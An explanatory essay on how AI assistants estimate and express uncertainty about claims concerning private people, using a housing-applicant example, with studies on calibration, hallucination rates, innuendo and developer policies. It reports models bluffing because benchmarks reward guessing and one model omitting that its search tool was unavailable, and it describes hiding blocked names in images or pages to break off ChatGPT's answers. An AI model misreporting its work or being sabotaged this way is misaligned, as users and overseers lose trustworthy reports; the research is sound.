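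Oumi's result roughly agrees with Xu and colleagues' when both are counted by answer. The Decoder reports that 56% of correct Overview answers in Oumi's test linked to pages that did not fully support them, up from 37% with an older Google model, although accuracy had improved. In Xu and colleagues' test, 58% of Overviews had at least one unsupported claim. Oumi's result looks much worse than Xu and colleagues' rate for single claims because Oumi counted whole answers.

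When an AI model searches more, its sources may support a smaller share of its claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research 130 questions and write reports with citations. For the leading models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. When GPT-5.4 could use its search tools only twice, 79% of its claims had support, compared with 17% when it could use them up to 150 times. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell less, from 80% to 58%. The scoring was strict, since each citation had to support all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, and newer models may do better. Still, a working link to a page about Martin Hale is weak evidence that the page supports the sentence citing it.

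Unsuitable sources are probably the hardest for the officer to notice, because the link works and the page contains the claim. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, tested seven chatbots on US election questions in September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited partisan sites that resemble local newspapers, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. The EBU's reviewers also found serious answers that relied on satire, company publicity and Reddit threads.

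Google seems to choose better sources than these examples suggest. Xu and colleagues found that the sites in its Overviews were more credible on average than those on the first page of search results, though slightly less credible than the top three results. But source quality was largely unrelated to whether the Overview reported the sources faithfully, so an assistant has to check both.

### Summing up the sources in one sentence

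ICD 206 strongly encourages analysts to add a source summary statement, which describes the strengths and weaknesses of the sources taken together. The officer has less time than an intelligence official, so an assistant should try to fit this into one sentence. For a claim about a person, the sentence should include:

- how many independent sources there are, leaving out copies;
- what kind of source the main one is;
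- exactly what it establishes, and when;
- the most important gap or conflict in the evidence.

A bad summary would be "Multiple reliable sources link Martin Hale to fraud." The "multiple" sources may be copies of one another, "reliable" is unexplained, and "link" could mean that Hale was only a witness. The summary also has no date, so the officer cannot tell whether the information is still current.

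A good one would be "The only original source is a local newspaper report from March 2019 that prosecutors had charged a Martin Hale with fraud. Two other sites copied it, and a search found no report of the outcome." The officer can see from this that the sources don't show a conviction, and can ask the applicant or the court how the case ended.

The assistant should write this sentence from details it recorded while grading each page. If it bases the sentence on its finished answer instead, it may repeat that answer's mistakes and make them look checked.

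## Estimating how likely the model is to be wrong

A good source summary shows the housing officer what the evidence is. The assistant also has to estimate how likely each claim is to be wrong, so it can identify which ones need a warning.

The earlier example of 100 applicants showed that a warning does little good if it casts equal doubt on right and wrong claims. Suppose instead that it appears on 15 of the 20 wrong claims and only 10 of the 80 right ones. Then 60% of the marked claims are wrong, compared with about 7% of the rest.

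### Ways of getting an estimate

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. After "Martin Hale has a conviction for", it might put 90% on "fraud", or it might spread the probability over fraud, theft and assault. A developer can read these probabilities with almost no extra computation, but they depend on wording as well as facts. A model may split its probability between "a conviction for fraud" and "a fraud conviction", which mean the same thing. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* that the simplest methods based on these probabilities count such variation in wording as uncertainty about the facts.

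The developer can also have the model state its confidence, as a percentage or in words. This takes little extra computation and works with any model, but the stated confidence is itself generated text, and a model can write "90%" simply because that figure is common in writing. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) found that how five commercial models expressed uncertainty depended heavily on the subject and on the conversation so far.

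In sampling, the system asks the model the same question several times and compares the meanings of the answers. If nine out of ten answers mention fraud, the model probably has some basis for the claim, but if the ten answers name six different offences, it is probably guessing. Maginative's *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI* describes a chatbot that gave three different wrong birthdays for one researcher, each of which would have looked plausible alone. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that a measure based on sampling was the most robust of the signals it tested, though generating the extra answers takes more computation.

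Comparing even two answers can help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four models on 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered normally in one condition. In the other, it wrote two answers, judged whether they were consistent, and withheld the answer if they were not. The table gives the share of questions with right and wrong answers in each condition. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the paper's scores, which add one point for a right answer and subtract one for a wrong one.

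| Model | Right, normally | Right, with check | Wrong, normally | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

If GPT-5 had marked its inconsistent answers with a warning instead of withholding them, the warning would have appeared on roughly two-thirds of the wrong answers and one in seven of the right ones. That would be useful, but 14% of the questions still got a wrong answer that passed the check because the model made compatible mistakes both times.

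A system with web access can instead check each claim against retrieved text, as Xu and colleagues did with AI Overviews. OpenAI used this method to grade biographies for its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document on the model's safety and performance. The checking models also make mistakes. When people rechecked a similar grader's work for the same card, they agreed with it on only 75% of claims, although OpenAI judged that in disagreements, the grader was right more often than the people.

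The last method examines the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between the question and the answer. Researchers look for patterns that correlate with whether the model knows something. Ferrando et al. (2024) used sparse autoencoders, tools that break this activity into more interpretable parts, and found patterns that indicate whether a model recognises a particular athlete or film. This method requires access to the model's internals, which a company that builds a tenant-screening tool on another company's assistant usually doesn't have.

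### Calibration error, and what it hides

Calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from the share of claims that prove right. A tester groups the claims by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group, and averages the gaps with more weight on the larger groups. Here are invented results for 100 claims:

| Stated confidence | Claims | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 (85%) | 10 points |
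| 70% | 30 | 15 (50%) | 20 points |
| 50% | 10 | 5 (50%) | 0 points |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 0, or 12 percentage points. Ulmer and colleagues measured errors of up to 44% in the commercial models they tested.

An assistant with a low calibration error may still fail to distinguish the claims it is more likely to get wrong. If it attaches "80% confident" to every one of 100 claims, and 80 are right, its calibration error is zero, but the officer can't tell which 20 to doubt. Suppose a second assistant also gets 80 of 100 claims right, but gives 95% confidence to 80 claims, of which 76 are right, and 20% confidence to the other 20, of which 4 are right. Its calibration error is also zero, but 16 of its 20 mistakes are in the low-confidence group, which is small enough for the officer to check.

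Researchers measure this ability to tell right claims from wrong ones with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The first assistant scores 50%, the same as tossing a coin, and the second scores about 88%.

Bad calibration is much easier to fix than a failure to separate right claims from wrong ones. An assistant that gives 99% to all its right claims and 90% to all its wrong ones is badly calibrated but separates them perfectly, so a developer who has checked enough of its answers can replace "90%" with a much lower number. Duan and colleagues do something similar with words, using a model's past answers to learn how much confidence each of its hedges deserves. These corrections can't help an assistant that gives every claim the same number.

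Their results on ordinary hedges were mixed. They gave each uncertainty word the probability that people associate with it, then tested whether those probabilities separated two models' right answers from their wrong ones. The words did better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where it tended to hedge its right answers more than its wrong ones. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's hedges beat both a token-probability method and a sampling method. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that works on one kind of question will work on another.

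An assistant can also be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated on private individuals. Suppose it states 90% confidence in each of 1,000 claims. Of these, 900 are about public figures, and 93% of them are correct. The other 100 are about private individuals, and 63% of them are correct. That makes 837 + 63 = 900 correct claims, so its overall calibration is perfect, but a claim about an applicant like Martin Hale has only a 63% chance of being correct. A developer who wants to know how well the assistant will do on housing applicants has to test it on people who are about as obscure.

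### When a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) provides some evidence about why models do badly on obscure people. It describes a circuit, or group of connected features, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. The circuit is active by default and makes the model reply that it lacks the information to answer. If a question names someone familiar to the model, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature suppresses this default and the model answers. The default stays on for an unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, so the model declines.

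The researchers then artificially switched on the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, and the model now claimed quite consistently that he plays chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the features changed the answer. Ferrando and co-authors found a similar effect in the other direction, where they could make a model refuse questions about people and things it knew.

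Anthropic found that the same failure can happen without interference. If the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the "known entity" feature may still suppress the default, and the model then generates a plausible but made-up answer.

The people most at risk from this are probably those whose names are familiar to the model but about whom it has learned few facts. For celebrities, both the name and the facts are familiar, and the model declines to answer about complete strangers because their names are unfamiliar. But a local councillor or a fiddler with a regional following may appear in the training text often enough for the model to recognise the name, while any particular fact, such as how a court case ended, appears once or never. A common name could also become familiar if the training text mentions several men called Martin Hale, even if none of it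 is about the applicant. Anthropic did not report testing this, but the mechanism as described does not rule it out.

Kalai and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion mathematically. A model that assigns probabilities to statements can also be used to test whether a statement is valid, by treating every statement above some probability as valid. They show that the model's error rate after its initial training is at least roughly twice the test's error rate, with some corrections, so a model that rarely generated errors would also be a good test. But nobody can learn to recognise a valid birthday from other people's birthdays, because there is no pattern. In a simplified setting, they also show that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Convictions of private individuals are more like birthdays than like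 capital cities, which appear so often that models rarely get them wrong.

The theorem describes a model before developers train it to decline questions, and that later training seems to produce roughly the circuit found in Claude. Anthropic's evidence is also limited, because its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and tracing one short prompt took researchers several hours. Current models are much more capable than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and many search the web before answering. But a model may still fill gaps in its search results from memory, and a familiar name could plausibly make that more likely.

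### How often models are wrong about people

OpenAI's PersonQA test measures how accurately models answer questions about people, using publicly available facts. The most recent results are in OpenAI's August 2025 model card for two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which could not search the web during the test.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share of attempted answers that were wrong |
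|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 35.6% | 36.1% | 28.3% | 50% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.8% | 49.1% | 21.1% | 62% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15.5% | 53.2% | 31.3% | 77% |

The smallest model had by far the least knowledge but declined to answer only slightly more often than o4-mini, so it made many more mistakes. Models with less knowledge did not decline proportionately more often. These are all small models, and OpenAI notes that small models have less knowledge and that web search tends to reduce such errors. GPT-4.5, a much larger model from earlier in 2025, was wrong on 19% of the questions, according to Techzine.

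The GPT-5 card uses biographies of notable people instead. Two charts published with it, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, show that about 3.7% of the claims in GPT-5's biographies were false without web access and 1.0% with it. For the older o3, the shares were about 24% and 5.7%. This is a large improvement, but it was measured on people notable enough to have public biographies. Even at a rate of 1% per claim, a biography with 30 claims would have about a 26% chance of containing at least one false claim if errors were independent.

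By September 2026, OpenAI had moved to a different test, and the hallucination section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no PersonQA results. The new test uses real conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These conversations are more realistic than quiz questions, but OpenAI chose them because they were prone to errors, so an officer can't use the rates to estimate how often Astra is wrong in ordinary use. The section also doesn't report separate results for questions about people. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations, and mentioned the hallucination test.

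The card also reports a test in which OpenAI gave the models tasks that would normally need a search while the search tool was unavailable, and counted how often the final answer did not disclose this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this disclosure ten times as often as Astra. This matters because an officer who reads "no criminal record found" needs to know whether a search took place.

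Data on private individuals is scarce. PPC Land describes a study of what models assert about people when given their names. The study counts criminal convictions among the most sensitive facts. On 100 public figures with extensive Wikipedia coverage, GPT-5 had an average F1 score of only 0.47. An abstract on OpenTrain AI, apparently from the same study, reports that GPT-4o produced 11 kinds of fact about everyday users with at least 60% accuracy, including gender, hair colour and languages. A model can often guess those from the name alone, so this accuracy is weak evidence that it has information about the person. A name does not indicate a conviction in the same way, but the model might still guess one.

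### Whether hedges match the model's own uncertainty

An assistant could have a reasonable internal estimate and still fail to express it. Researchers call a model faithfully calibrated if the confidence its words convey matches its internal confidence. *MetaFaith* (2025) illustrates this with the sentence "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which makes one claim decisively and the other less so. The score for an answer is

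1 − the average of |decisiveness − internal confidence| over its claims.

Decisiveness is how certain a claim sounds to a reader, on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers usually estimate internal confidence by having the model answer again many times and checking how many of the new answers contradict the claim. Suppose an assistant writes "Martin Hale is a builder, and he has a conviction for fraud", with a decisiveness of 1 for both claims. If it nearly always calls him a builder in its other answers (confidence 0.9) but mentions the conviction in only half of them (0.5), the gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0.1 and 0.5. The average gap is 0.3, so the score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Rewriting the second claim to sound about 50% certain would raise the score to 0.95.

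A model that is confident about most test questions could score well by always sounding certain. To prevent this, *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) groups answers by internal confidence and weights each group equally, so a model must also express uncertainty when its internal confidence is low to score well.

Duan and colleagues cite several studies that found a persistent gap between how decisive models sound and how confident they are internally. Ulmer and colleagues compared hedges with correctness and found that some models used hedges perfectly, while others hedged more when they were right than when they were wrong. Training the model or rewriting its answers can narrow the gap. The system in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* adjusts the hedges in a finished answer to fit a separate confidence estimate, which worked consistently better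 than instructing the model to hedge properly.

However, a hedge that faithfully reflects a model's confidence can still mislead if that confidence is misplaced. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) emphasises that faithful calibration compares a model's words with its internal confidence, whereas ordinary calibration compares its confidence with the facts. If a model is internally certain that someone has a criminal conviction when they don't, and says so without hedging, it gets a perfect score for faithfulness.

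### Tests that reward bluffing

One explanation for the gap is that developers train and choose models with tests that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) makes this argument, and Kalai and colleagues develop it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has at least a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while a model that declines has none, so guessing can only help a model's score.

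The GPT-5 card compares two models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues also used. It reports that o4-mini was right 24% of the time and wrong 75% of the time. GPT-5's small reasoning model was right 22% of the time and wrong only 26% of the time, because it declined about half of the questions. Accuracy alone puts o4-mini two points ahead, but if a point were subtracted for each wrong answer, it would score −51 and the GPT-5 model −4.

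In a talk titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) argued that later training destroys the calibration models have after their initial training, because it treats "I don't know" as just another error. The GPT-5 card describes a related risk that models may learn to sound confident even when their reasoning shows doubt, because a successful bluff earns a high reward.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should penalise errors and state the penalty in each question. Their consistency check lowered all four models' scores under ordinary accuracy but raised them when the questions stated the scoring, which would give developers a reason to adopt the check. Without the check, the models were still overconfident even when the penalty was stated. When a wrong answer lost three or nine points, each of them would have scored higher by never answering.

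The argument about incentives is persuasive, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the bluffing in real assistants comes from those incentives. The remedy also has gaps, some of which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Users rarely state a penalty. A housing officer won't type "a wrong answer loses nine points" before asking about Martin Hale, so the assistant has to infer the stakes from the question. A test that scores answers only as right, wrong or declined also gives no credit for using "probably" appropriately.

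### Confident answers about a namesake

All of these methods can fail together when the source describes someone else. Suppose the assistant retrieves an accurate newspaper report about a different Martin Hale, who lives two towns away. Because the report contains "convicted of fraud", the model assigns a high probability to those words and states high confidence if asked. Ten samples agree because they all rely on the same report, and a check against the retrieved text finds clear support. The model's internal activity may not reveal the error either, because the model does have information about a Martin Hale. A faithful assistant would then state the conviction without a hedge.

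In this case the methods estimate whether the report says that Martin Hale has a conviction, but the officer asked whether the applicant has one. If the assistant is 99% sure about the report but only the name and region match, the chance that the claim is true of the applicant may be nearer 20%, as it was with five men of that name. An outdated report causes a similar failure. The claim that Hale faces a charge will appear in every sample if none of them draws on the acquittal.

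Sampling becomes more useful if the system also varies its searches. It could search for the name with other towns, ages and occupations, and treat conflicting details as a sign that more than one man has that name. This still fails if the convicted man is the only Martin Hale online. The assistant therefore needs a separate estimate of how likely it is to have the right man, even when the model repeats the claim consistently.

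## Deciding whether to state the claim, ask a question or leave it out

Once the assistant has estimated how likely it is that the fraud conviction belongs to the applicant, it can state the claim, ask the housing officer for more information, or leave the claim out because the evidence is too weak. Stating the claim with a hedge may not protect the applicant, because several experiments suggest that an accusation can damage someone even when readers notice the doubt attached to it.

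### How hedged accusations stick

In *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (1981), the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues had students read headlines about unfamiliar political candidates and rate the candidates. Some headlines asserted a link to something disreputable, some asked about it ("Is Bob Talbert Linked With Mafia?"), some denied it, and some were neutral. The questions hurt the candidates' ratings nearly as much as the assertions did. Even the denials led to worse ratings than the neutral headlines.

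Later summaries disagree about the size of the effect. *The Future of Action Video Games in Psychological Research and Application*, which cites the experiments in a discussion of press coverage, says innuendo had almost as much effect as direct accusation. Kapferer, writing about rumours and denials, says it was clearly less persuasive but still harmful. Both report that innuendo kept its effect even when its source had a poor reputation.

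A question can incriminate someone because people assume the questioner has a reason for asking it. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, argued that observers take a leading question as a sign that the questioner has evidence. An assistant that asks "Do you mean the Martin Hale who was convicted of fraud?" has therefore already partly accused the applicant. It could instead ask "What is the applicant's year of birth?", which also helps identify the right Martin Hale but doesn't mention a crime.

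Qualifiers may also lose their effect with time. Stanley, Yang and Marsh (2019), in *When the Unlikely Becomes Likely*, showed people statements with qualifiers such as "certain" or "impossible". Two days later, participants rated those statements as more likely to be true than new ones, even in three studies where every qualifier had cast doubt on its statement. Seeing a statement once made it easier to read the second time, and people seem to have taken that ease as a sign of truth. Further studies suggested that forgetting the qualifier did not explain the effect.

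This resembles the truth effect, in which people believe a statement more after they have met it before. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* lists rumours among the many kinds of statement that show it. According to Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, the effect is usually largest for ambiguous statements. A claim that a stranger has a fraud conviction is probably ambiguous to the officer, who has no other knowledge to test it against. But Stanley and colleagues' comparison was with statements that people had never seen. An officer who decides within minutes of reading "possibly" may still give the word some weight.

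The experiment closest to the officer's situation tested "allegedly" and similar expressions. In *Clear judgments based on unclear evidence* (2018), Baum, Rabovsky and colleagues taught 32 people to associate unfamiliar faces with spoken sentences. Some sentences were neutral, some presented bad behaviour as fact, and some presented it as gossip, for example with "people say". The participants then judged each person as negative or neutral based on what they had learned.

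| What participants had heard | Judged negative | Likeability (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral information | 7% | 3.38 |
| Bad behaviour, as fact | 95% | 1.82 |
| Bad behaviour, as gossip | 93% | 1.84 |

The pattern was the same in a second experiment with 24 people, where 92% of judgments were negative for both facts and gossip. These participants also rated the gossip as less trustworthy than the facts, so they had noticed the qualifiers but apparently did not use them when judging the person.

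The study has some weaknesses. Participants who half believed an accusation could only answer "negative" or "neutral", which may have hidden a difference, though the likeability scale allowed finer answers and also showed no difference. The qualifiers were also fairly weak. In a separate check of the first experiment's sentences, they lowered the average trustworthiness rating only from 6.65 to 5.70 on a scale from 1 to 11. Participants also made no decisions that would affect a real person.

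Naming a weak source may not do much to protect the person a claim is about. In *Emotional news affects social judgments independent of perceived media credibility*, negative headlines made readers judge the people they were about more harshly, whether or not the readers trusted the news source.

### When a warning or a correction works

Other experiments are more encouraging. In *The influence of fake news on face-trait learning*, people judged faces paired with positive headlines as more trustworthy than faces paired with negative ones, but the difference was no longer significant when the headlines were tagged "disputed". One plausible reason is that a tag is separate from the sentence and labels it as disputed, while "allegedly" is easy to skip. Newspapers also use "allegedly" about people who turn out to be guilty, so readers may have learned to discount it.

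Outright retractions often work too. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) gave participants 27 statements about a fictitious man, John. One described him doing something very immoral, such as having an affair with his best friend's wife. For some participants, a later statement retracted this accusation. The retracted accusation had no detectable effect on their final impression of John in two of three experiments, but it did in the third. Pooling these results with four earlier experiments gave no conclusive evidence of lasting harm.

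Earlier research reviewed by Mickelberg and colleagues suggests that a retraction works less well when the accusation fits what people already believe. A false diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression still affected how people judged a patient after it was corrected. A false report that a politician had taken a felon's money also affected judgments after it was corrected, but only among supporters of the other party. An officer who already suspects an applicant may be similarly hard to correct.

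A retraction also requires someone to know that the claim is false, whereas a hedge only tells the officer that it might be. The success of retractions is therefore weak evidence that hedges work. If the assistant finds out that it described the wrong man, it should explain the mistake. *Displacing Misinformation about Events* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2015) tested responses to innuendo about a fictional state senator and found that an alternative explanation corrected people's beliefs better than a denial. For the officer, "the convicted man is another Martin Hale, who was born in 1961" is probably better than "Martin Hale was not convicted".

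Volunteering a denial is riskier, because people may later remember the denied claim as true. Maciuszek and Polczyk (2017), in *There was not, they did not*, played people a description of a house that mentioned some objects, denied others ("there is no porch") and left others out. People tested immediately afterwards were no more likely to report the denied objects as present than the unmentioned ones. Those tested a week later wrongly reported, on average, 3.0 of the 6 denied objects as present, compared with 1.8 of the 6 unmentioned ones. The gap was wider for objects that would be unusual in a house, such as barbed wire.

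Maciuszek and Polczyk accept that the cause may be mentioning an object rather than denying it. Either way, an assistant should not write "I found no evidence that Martin Hale committed fraud" if the officer asked only whether he would be a good tenant. If the officer asked about a criminal record, they already have the possibility in mind, so a general answer adds little harm.

### A threshold for stating a claim

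Let *p* be the probability that the whole claim is true of the applicant. Compared with saying nothing, stating a true claim brings a benefit *B* and stating a false one causes a harm *C*. On average, stating the claim therefore gains

*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Stating the claim has a positive expected value only if *p*, the probability that it is true, is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*), where *B* is the benefit of stating a true claim and *C* is the harm of stating a false one. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 9/(1 + 9), or 90%.

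| Harm of a false claim, compared with the benefit of a true one | State the claim only above |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 80% |
| 9 times | 90% |
| 19 times | 95% |
| 99 times | 99% |

In the first version of the Martin Hale example, the assistant was 90% sure of each of the man's identity, the sources and its own reading of them, so the claim was about 73% likely to be true. With *B* set at 1 and *C* at 9, the expected value of stating it would be 0.73 − 0.27 × 9, or −1.7. So even when a claim is probably true, the assistant sometimes should not state it.

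A matching full date of birth makes the identity almost certain, but if the other two probabilities stay at 90%, the claim is only about 81% likely to be true, which is still too low to pass. If the assistant then finds the court's own record and checks the claim against it, raising each of those two probabilities to 98%, the claim is about 96% likely to be true and passes.

A hedge lowers the threshold only if it reduces the harm of false claims by a larger proportion than the benefit of true ones. If "possibly" makes officers ignore half of all claims, true and false alike, it halves both *B* and *C*, and *C*/(*B* + *C*) stays at 90%. The threshold also stays the same if readers ignore the hedge, as Baum and colleagues' participants seem to have done. But a hedge might lead officers to ask applicants about the conviction before deciding. If that cut the harm from 9 to 2 and the benefit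 only from 1 to 0.8, the threshold would fall to 2/2.8, or about 71%, and the 73% claim would just pass.

The assistant can use the same values to decide when to ask a question. Suppose that in each of 100 cases, five men share the applicant's name, he is equally likely to be any of them, and the sources are right. If the assistant states the conviction every time, it makes 20 true claims and 80 false ones and scores 20 − 80 × 9 = −700. Leaving the conviction out scores zero. If the assistant asks for the year of birth and states the conviction only when the year matches, it makes the same 20 true claims and, on average, about 1.3 false ones, for a total of about +8. Asking for the full date of birth removes nearly all the false matches and raises the total to about +20.

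Asking the question is better here than stating the claim or leaving it out, unless the burden on the officer or the applicant outweighs the benefit. The full date is more than twice as valuable as the year because each remaining error is so serious.

### Whose losses count

Somebody has to choose *B* and *C*, and the people who can choose them seldom bear the harm. The officer, the neighbours and the housing provider get most of the benefit of a true claim, while the applicant bears most of the harm of a false one. If a company sells a screening tool to landlords and counts only its customers' losses, it counts a false claim as one lost tenant, whom the landlord can usually replace. *C* may then be no larger than *B*, and the threshold falls to 50%.

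A company that worries mainly about being sued may withhold well-documented facts about politicians and businessmen who have lawyers, while repeating weak claims about people who are unlikely to sue. A tenant who loses a flat because of such a claim, for example, won't sue if he never learns the reason.

A fairer method would count all losses equally, whoever bears them. The values would still vary by case, since an old fraud conviction may matter a great deal to a charity choosing a treasurer and very little to a landlord who holds a deposit. A rough comparison from criminal law is William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Read as a ratio of harms, it gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%. But the applicant, unlike a defendant in court, usually gets no hearing, which is a reason to set *C* higher.

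Another reason is that an assistant can repeat its mistakes. If one careless landlord confuses an applicant with another man, the applicant loses one flat. If many landlords use the same assistant, it can make the same mistake each time he applies, and he may be unable to rent anywhere in the region. The total harm is probably greater than the sum of the harms from unrelated refusals, because he has nowhere left to go.

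### What leaving it out costs

The evidence on innuendo favours withholding weak claims, particularly about private individuals. The assistant usually can't reach the reader later to correct a mistake, and the person it described may never learn of the mistake. The law also often treats someone who repeats a rumour much like the person who started it. But withholding claims also harms people. In 100 cases like the 73% case, withholding every claim below 90% would protect 27 applicants from a false claim and keep 73 true convictions from the officer.

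Some of those convictions matter to people with little power. A tenant may want to know that a landlord has been fined for illegal evictions, and a woman may want to know that a new partner has a record of violence. Voters have a strong claim to know about a candidate's documented misconduct. *B* is large in these cases, which lowers the threshold. Politicians are also easier to identify than housing applicants and better able to answer a false claim in public, so an assistant that applied one strict rule to everybody would be protecting politicians when they need it least.

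Fear of liability could push companies towards such a rule. After a German court held Google liable for an AI Overview, Manic (2026) predicted in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* that answer engines would stop naming businesses whose identity was ambiguous. If they do the same with people, it will be harder to find information about those with common names, which could be good or bad.

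Readers may also misinterpret silence. An officer who asks whether Martin Hale has a criminal record and gets a paragraph about his building firm may conclude that Hale has none. In the formula, this raises *B*, the benefit of stating a true claim, because stating it also prevents a false reassurance. If *B* tripled, the threshold would fall from 90% to 9/12, or 75%.

Leaving a claim out can also count against someone. In *The innuendo effect*, Kervyn, Bergsieker and Fiske found that when a speaker gave only positive information and left out something relevant, listeners inferred that the missing part was bad. The officer who reads only about Hale's carpentry may wonder why the assistant avoided the question. What the officer infers probably depends on how obvious the omission is.

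The assistant should therefore disclose that it has not answered the question, without implying that it found something. "I found something about a Martin Hale but can't confirm that it concerns the applicant" is itself an innuendo. A vaguer refusal has the same problem if the assistant gives it only when it has found something. Officers who see "no record found" for some applicants and "I can't help with that" for others will soon learn that the second answer means there was a finding.

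The assistant could give the same answer about every private individual whose record it can't establish, whatever its search returned. It could explain that web searches are a poor way to check criminal records because they miss most cases and confuse people with the same name. It could then refer the officer to whatever official check the law allows. This answer reveals nothing about Hale in particular and doesn't imply that his record is clean. But it won't satisfy an officer who wants an answer now, and some officers will run an ordinary search and see the articles without any warning. Another option is to show uncertain passages and highlight them. Researchers have compared this directly with hiding them.

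### ChatGPT's blocked names

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". Its answer stopped at the name and an error message appeared. They soon found other names that caused the same error, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

The likely reason is obvious for at least two of these. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT said he had gone to prison in a bribery scandal, when he was the whistleblower. Turley, an American law professor, had complained that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment accusation against him. Blocking their names prevented the model from repeating such claims, but also from writing anything true about either man.

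The block applied to a string of letters, so it affected everyone with the name. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have ChatGPT sort the class list, and a job applicant called David Faber could not get help with a CV with his name at the top. This is conflation again, but by a filter rather than the model. One David Mayer, a theatre historian who died in 2023, had earlier had trouble with a US security list because a wanted militant had used his name as an alias. No good evidence links ChatGPT's block to him.

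The filter also made sabotage possible. Riley Goodside, an engineer known for testing language models, showed that an image containing a blocked name in barely visible text could make ChatGPT break off its answer. Someone could presumably have hidden such a name in a web page to stop ChatGPT from summarising it.

OpenAI restored the name "David Mayer" within days, saying one of its tools had flagged it by mistake. Several of the other names were still blocked at that point. A filter like this is understandable as an emergency measure when a model keeps repeating a libel, but it is a poor long-term solution. A better solution would block the false claim about the particular person, which requires the system to identify who the conversation is about.

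### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out the rules the company wants its models to follow. It tells them to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information is somewhere online, but lets them share generally public information about public figures. Whether a fact counts as private depends partly on context. It is unclear, for example, whether a housing applicant's old conviction counts as private, since a court may have announced it publicly.

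The *Model Spec* ranks a confident right answer as best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This agrees with the threshold argument that silence is better than a wrong claim. But the ranking doesn't show how much better each outcome is than the next, so it doesn't settle how sure the model should be before it makes a claim. It also ranks answers by their value to the user, and a hedged wrong answer about Martin Hale may be almost as bad for him as a confident one.

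OpenAI's rules on handling uncertainty are fairly easy to override. Zvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the February 2025 version's "Express uncertainty" rule and its rule on asking clarifying questions as guidelines, the lowest level in the chain of command. A screening company that builds on OpenAI's model could remove both the hedge and the question by instructing the model to answer only "yes" or "no". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company never to use its hidden instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but that commitment does not bind the screening company.

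Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgment. It asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to weigh the probability and severity of harm, including harm to people outside the conversation. Claude also has to balance values that include individual privacy and access to information. The constitution warns that unhelpful answers aren't automatically safe. This approach comes closest to the threshold reasoning, since the strength of evidence required depends on how much harm an error would do. However, an applicant can't use the constitution to predict what Claude will tell a landlord.

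In 2025, Google's policy guidelines for the Gemini app listed false information that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances among the outputs the app should avoid. A false report of a conviction that makes a man lose his home could arguably count as financial harm, but the rule did not mention reputation, and its examples concerned matters such as medical advice and disaster alerts. The guidelines also did not cover the AI Overviews in Google Search, where the false claims about MacIsaac appeared.

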